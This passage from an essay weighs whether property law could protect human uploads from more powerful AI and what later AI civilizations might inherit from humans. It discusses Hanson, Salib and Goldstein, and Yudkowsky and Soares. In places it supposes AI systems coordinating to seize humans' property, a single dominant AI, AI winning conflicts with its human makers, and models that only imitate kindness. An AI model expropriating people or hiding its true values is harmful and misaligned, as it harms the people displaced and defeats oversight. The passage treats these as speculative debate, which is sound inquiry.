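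Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI becomes powerful enough to need no partners, or if AI systems coordinate so well that they can protect one another's property while taking everyone else's. He thinks there is a 5 to 10 per cent chance that AI will improve its own software explosively, which he worries could lead to a single dominant AI. Otherwise, he expects AI to join the existing economy gradually and rely on its laws. He points out that Amazon does not rob people who sell ice cream on the beach, though it is far better organised than they are. His clearest counterexample is Tasmania, where British colonists destroyed a much weaker society that shared no laws with them.

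*Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that a stronger agent gains by taking someone's resources if they are worth more to it than the cost of taking them plus whatever the owner would have produced with them. A retired upload produces nothing, so its only protection is the cost of taking its property, including any damage to everyone else's confidence. The post nevertheless reports a partial shift towards Hanson's view that law could protect people from far more powerful AI.

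In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also propose giving AI rights, such as the right to make contracts and own property. Assadi says their argument assumes that AI will want to buy human labour. Their argument therefore gives little protection to uploads that AI has already replaced. His own argument could still protect them, as long as uploads and AI hold property under the same law.

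AI with property rights could also demand wages, which would make it more expensive to use in place of uploads. But Assadi expects companies to train AI systems that willingly pay back their training costs, so uploads might gain little.

Uploads could also try to pay AI for loyalty. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson suggests contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. He thinks this would be easier than proving that AI will always have benign values. A reader replied that property ownership is a social convention. Uploads would have nothing to pay with if AI stopped recognising their property.

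### Who owns a copy?

All of these arguments depend on an upload being able to own things, and a court might rule that it can't. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson recalls that when he asked his students what should happen if he chose to become a robot, they said he should lose all his human privileges. That was only one class, but Caplan also expected the law to treat uploads with little sympathy.

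Scanning with present methods would destroy the brain, so courts would first have to decide whether the person had died. If so, the estate would go to the heirs and the upload would start with nothing. A person could put money in a trust for the upload beforehand, but an upload with no right to sue would have to rely on the trustee's honesty. If the law treated the upload as the same person, the upload could keep that person's savings, but courts would need a way to distinguish it from a chatbot trained on the person's diary.

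Copying also complicates ownership. If Ana has $10 million and makes a million copies of herself, an equal split would leave each with about $10. If only the first upload keeps the money, the others start poor even though they remember earning it. Ana could settle the division by contract before copying, but someone who stole her stored file could make copies that had never agreed to any division. The company that paid for the scan might also claim to own the file, and a court that accepted that claim for a running mind would be approving a form of slavery.

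Voting would be even harder to arrange. If every copy could vote, a rich clan could make enough copies to form a majority. Running 100,000 extra copies for an hour would cost $4 billion at Binder's price, but only $1 million at $10 an hour each. If designed AI could vote on the same terms, the hardware for one upload could run 1,250 to 2,500 AI voters. Allowing one vote per original human would prevent this, but the 1,000 clans that do most of the work in Hanson's economy would then have 1,000 votes against billions of biological humans. Under any of these rules, a majority with different interests could gain control over uploads' savings.

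A law that denied personhood to AI might also deny it to uploads by accident. If the law defined AI as any software that performs tasks requiring human intelligence, it would include uploads. If it included only systems that people had designed or trained, an unaltered upload might be exempt, but could lose that exemption after a few improvements to its brain. A law that protected all software minds would not have to distinguish uploads from AI, and AI systems that depended on it would have a reason to keep it. A separate law for uploads could give them better terms, but AI systems could repeal it without giving up any of their own rights.

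## How much would a later AI civilization inherit from humans?

Uploads could lose their jobs and wealth and still shape a later AI civilization, if its minds worked partly as human minds do or lived under institutions that humans had devised. A trait counts as inherited only if later minds would have lacked it without us. Any capable AI would probably do arithmetic, and perhaps trade, even if it had learned nothing from humans. Jokes and the seven-day week are better evidence of inheritance, because machines have no obvious reason to invent them independently.

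### Why an old engineer wants old software to last

In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson compared influencing the distant future to standing in a river and trying to affect somebody far downstream. Splashing or adding a rock does almost nothing, because the river soon flows as before. Many social changes fade in the same way. If someone opens an extra sandwich shop, one shop may soon fail and leave the town with as many as it had. Shared arrangements such as languages, laws and the locations of cities last longer because they are hard to change. But for billions of years the usual way to influence the distant future has been to have offspring, and Hanson took that track record as evidence that it works. The world keeps adjusting to whatever fills it, which makes room for more things of the same kind.

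His blog post *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy* applies this to software, using the example of an older engineer at Microsoft in 1990 who wants as much influence as possible on the software of 2016. She should hope that Microsoft's systems stay dominant, because her work fits them and engineers who move to a new system will redesign much of it. A young engineer with the same ambition should hope that a new system takes over, because he can write for it from the start. Someone who just wants good software would want old systems to be replaced neither too fast nor too slowly.

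Hanson treats human minds as an old system around which people have built their offices, courts and armies. If ordinary software replaces people directly, its engineers will copy what they understand of the brain, which may not be much. By the time they understand it better, they may have invested so much in other designs that switching to brain-like ones is not worthwhile.

If uploads come first, they can step into existing jobs, firms and professions with few changes, because they behave like the people they replace. Their engineers would also take brains apart and modify them, more successfully than biological researchers could have. Most modifications would be small, and people would choose those that worked well with existing jobs and customs, so minds and institutions would change together. Developers of designed AI would then have a reason to use pieces of emulated brains, which would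 already fit the economy. Hanson therefore expected a gradual handover in which later minds kept more of the human mind than if designed AI had come first.

He conceded that designed AI might still displace the uploads, but he thought this less certain than the displacement of biological humans because uploads can improve in more ways. His argument about legacy holds even if uploads are displaced, because it only requires them to keep their position long enough for others to build around them.

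### Would uploads make the human era longer?

Hanson wrote that the future would resemble us for "longer" if uploads came first, measuring this in doublings of the economy, but his own starting case produces no extra doublings. If designed AI needs twenty more doublings of innovation, it arrives after twenty doublings whether uploads appear halfway through or never. In both cases, human minds, biological or uploaded, do most of the work until then. Uploads just shorten the last ten doublings to ten months in total.

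Any extra doublings would have to come from uploads being cheaper than people. Hanson reasoned that they would be, so firms would go on using human minds for tasks that they would otherwise have given to software. Suppose an upload does a job for a tenth of a person's wage. Designed AI then has to be ten times cheaper to replace the upload than to replace the person. If AI's cost relative to an upload's halves each time the economy doubles, that takes another 3.3 doublings. But Binder estimates that the first uploads would cost far more than people. If so, they would not delay AI at all until somebody made them cheaper.

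The contrast between a gradual and an abrupt handover is also weaker than it was in 2016. Even then, Hanson accepted that designed AI might move into human jobs one at a time and leave cities, firms and professions much as they were. He thought larger changes were plausible because machines might have very different costs and strengths from people. His best guess was that a robot society would be organised like the largest software systems of the time. Language models fit human workplaces better than that software did. They take instructions in English and read documents written for people, so a firm can give one some of a clerk's work without redesigning the office.

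### What horses left to cars

A reader of the blog post asked what lasting influence horses, which came between walking and the car, had on transport. If horses left little behind, uploads might too. Someone answered that horses' needs were so close to human needs that people had not changed much to accommodate them.

That answer supports Hanson in one way. Uploads would also need much the same social world as biological humans, so we should expect them to keep that world in use rather than add distinctive features to it. But horses had longer to have a lasting effect. In a Hoover Institution discussion, Matthew Lowenstein said that horses were essential to economic life for nearly 6,000 years, until the mid-20th century. At Hanson's round figures of 1,000 years per doubling of the economy for farming and 15 for industry, that is about 18 doublings, or somewhat fewer because early industry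 grew more slowly, compared with ten for uploads in his starting case.

Other technologies have left more to their successors. Horses pulled coal wagons along rails in north-east England before locomotives did. George Stephenson built his locomotives for nearly the same width of track, and much of the world still uses it. The QWERTY layout dates from typewriters of the 1870s and is still used on touchscreen phones.

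Steam power left a shorter legacy. Steam-driven factories ran all their machines by belts from a long rotating shaft, and when owners first bought electric motors, many used them to turn the same shaft. Within a few decades they had given each machine its own motor and begun to arrange factories around the flow of work. An industrial economy doubles twice in thirty years, so in an economy that doubled every month, the equivalent delay would be two months.

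Practices tend to last longer when many people would have to change them at once. A railway that adopts a new gauge cannot exchange trains with its neighbours, whereas a factory owner can move the machines without asking anyone. Uploads would therefore probably have their most lasting influence on things that many parties share, such as contract law, accounting rules and languages. Emulated brain parts seem less likely to last, because a developer who finds a better way to build a mind can use it alone, as long as the new mind can still communicate with the others. Even shared standards might not last as long among machines, since software can translate between two formats far more easily than a train can change its wheels.

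A legacy can be durable but trivial. Railways inherited their track width from horse-drawn wagons, but horses gain nothing from this. An AI civilization might likewise keep double-entry bookkeeping and the English alphabet for a thousand doublings, even if no one in it enjoyed music.

### Learning from human writing

Hanson wrote both essays assuming that designed AI would take from humans mainly what programmers understood about brains. Language models also absorb a great deal from human writing that no programmer understood or chose to include.

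Several writers describe generative AI as a form of cultural transmission. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* places large models in the same family as Wikipedia and argues that we can learn more about their effects from earlier cultural technologies than from worrying about superintelligent agents. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in a March 2026 talk that the economist Brad DeLong reposted, called generative AI "mechanized/prosthetic tradition". He argued that these systems retrieve and recombine the formulas in their training data, and that human culture is fairly formulaic too.

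If the comparison is right, a language model inherits human culture in roughly the way a library does. This inheritance is large, and in one respect more durable than an upload's. The original texts remain available, so a developer can train on them again after a hundred generations of AI, whereas a lineage of modified brains moves further from its source with every change unless somebody restores an old copy. However, human writing would become a small part of all text. If the amount of text doubles whenever the economy does, and AI writes everything new, the human share falls to about 0.1 per cent after ten doublings. Its influence could still be larger than its share, because the AI's own writing would draw on it.

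Developers also pass on some human ideas deliberately. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, expresses the hope that the makers of such systems can help them "embody the best in humanity". According to Anthropic, Claude uses the document to write training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible answers, which the company can use to train future versions. An earlier AI can therefore help pass human intentions to a later one. But the company can rewrite the document before any new version, so it remains uncertain how long anyone will want AI to pass these intentions on.

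### The actress in the bar

A system can learn to predict what people say without becoming like them. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), illustrates this with an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She has to know each one individually, and she may become very good at acting drunk, but she does not get drunk. Being drunk would make her predictions worse, because she might confuse one customer with another, so training that rewarded good predictions would steer her away from drunkenness.

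Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people often predict anger by feeling a little of it themselves. They think this works because all human brains have the same basic structure, so each of us can use our own as a model of someone else's. A language model starts without such a brain and has to learn about anger from the outside. They conclude that even an AI trained only on humanity's kindest words would be imitating kindness.

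The actress analogy assumes part of its conclusion, since the actress has a sober self before she enters the bar. A language model has no such earlier self, and training on human text forms whatever it has instead. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* argues that a system trained for one purpose can develop other abilities because they help with it. Predicting text could therefore produce something that works like a human motive in some respects, but it need not. The same essay also argues that these models are new kinds of mind whose differences from us we should recognise. Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to say that kind words alone are weak evidence of kindness.

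How much AI inherits from humans also depends on post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report that this stage makes models less human-like, in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares models from the same family, with and without post-training, as they continue the same passages. It argues that post-training moves a model's wording away from ordinary human text towards a narrower assistant style. A change in style is weak evidence of a change in values, since a doctor also writes letters differently from how she talks. Still, it suggests that commercial training can reduce some of the resemblance to humans that models gain from human writing, and that developers have done this within a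 few years, while people are still their main customers.

An upload avoids the actress problem, because an accurate emulation copies the mechanism behind the anger. When GPT-3 was still in the news, Hanson said in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that a world of brain emulations would contain "much more of what most of us would count as human value" than one run by AI based on language models.

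### Descendants with other priorities

Hanson has nevertheless come to describe designed AI as family, arguing in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that future AIs are "literally our descendants". He defined a person's "genes" as whatever in them codes for their own and their descendants' behaviour, which for at least ten thousand years has been mostly culture. Developers are giving AI human tendencies such as laughter, love and respect for law, and he expected AI to pass these on to the AI it builds. He therefore thought that treating AI as a rival tribe was as mistaken as forbidding anyone to leave Earth because people in space might one day outnumber those who stayed.

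*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that this definition mixes separate lines of inheritance. AI may inherit our memes, units of culture that people copy from one another, but it does not inherit our DNA unless someone makes a considerable effort to preserve it. On this view, people who dislike the prospect are not making an evolutionary mistake, because they belong to one lineage and are objecting to competition from another. The objection also applies to uploads. An upload keeps the brain that someone's genes helped to build but has no cells to carry those genes, so a person who cared only about DNA would have little reason to prefer uploads to AI.

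Most people care about more than either kind of lineage, and calling AI a descendant does not show how much else it will keep. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that a mind's training reveals little about what it will want in new circumstances. Hanson (2025), reviewing the book in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objected that by the same reasoning we would have to condemn any changed descendants, including biological ones. This fairly challenges anyone who expects human values to stay fixed, but biological descendants have so far inherited much the same brain, which limits how far they can change. Uploads would start with that limit, unlike designed AI.

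Hanson's *AI is Acceleration* predicts that AI will inherit many of our features, change its priorities and win its conflicts with its human ancestors, as younger generations usually have. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he wrote that minds "made in our image" would take their norms from their culture but change them faster than we do. He thought we should accept this if the changes are similar in style and degree to what biological humans would have produced anyway. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that capitalism will evolve new cultures for AI and worries that laws tying AI to human culture would prevent it. One reader asked why anybody would want AI to evolve new cultures, since the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out altogether.

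Hanson's position in these essays therefore differs from his earlier advice to people who want the future to contain "things like typical humans". A parent may be glad to have descendants and still care a lot about what they become. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Richard Hanania called the AIs that Hanson expects our "deformed and misshapen descendants", which would have something in common with us at least for a while.

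### Three histories compared

The table compares what might survive if uploads come first and designed AI replaces them, if AI takes over and nobody ever makes uploads, and if AI takes over and later makes uploads as a small minority.

| What might survive | Uploads, then AI | AI alone | AI, then a minority of uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written knowledge and culture | Yes, through texts and uploads' memories | Yes, through texts | Yes, mostly through texts |
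| Institutions | Uploads keep using them, then AI adapts or replaces them | AI adapts or replaces them directly | AI has probably changed them before uploads arrive |
| The brain's way of working | In uploads, and perhaps as parts of later AI | Only what engineers understood and found useful | In uploads, with little effect on AI |
| Human feelings and motives | In uploads, though competition selects among them | Only if training produces something like them | In uploads, probably with less selection for work |
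| Particular people | Many copies of a few, if they can afford to run | Biological humans only | Those whom somebody chooses to scan and support |

Written culture has a good chance of surviving in all three histories, as long as later minds keep using it. Uploads could add the part of human life that people never wrote down, such as how a musician hears a wrong note or a parent picks out one child's voice in a playground. Nobody knows how much of this a language model can reconstruct from text and recordings. This unwritten part might matter a great deal to someone deciding whether the future still contained people, even if it mattered little to an employer.

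The histories also draw on different people. In Hanson's upload economy, fewer than a thousand originals supply most of the minds, and their parents and grandparents have some influence through them. Training data comes from millions of writers, although those who write often and in widely used languages count for more. A few companies also decide which tendencies to strengthen. A typical person might therefore have more influence through text than through an upload economy that never copied them, even if that economy preserved human minds in much more detail.

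Uploads that arrived late would probably do more to preserve people than to influence AI. Few would need to compete for ordinary jobs, so there would be less pressure to copy only the most productive, and their sponsors could choose a much wider range of personalities. But AI developers would by then have designs that worked without emulated tissue, so Hanson's remark that late knowledge of the brain may not be worth transferring would apply. The exception would be an AI, or an owner of one, that valued human ways of thinking for their own sake and was willing to redesign other minds to include them.
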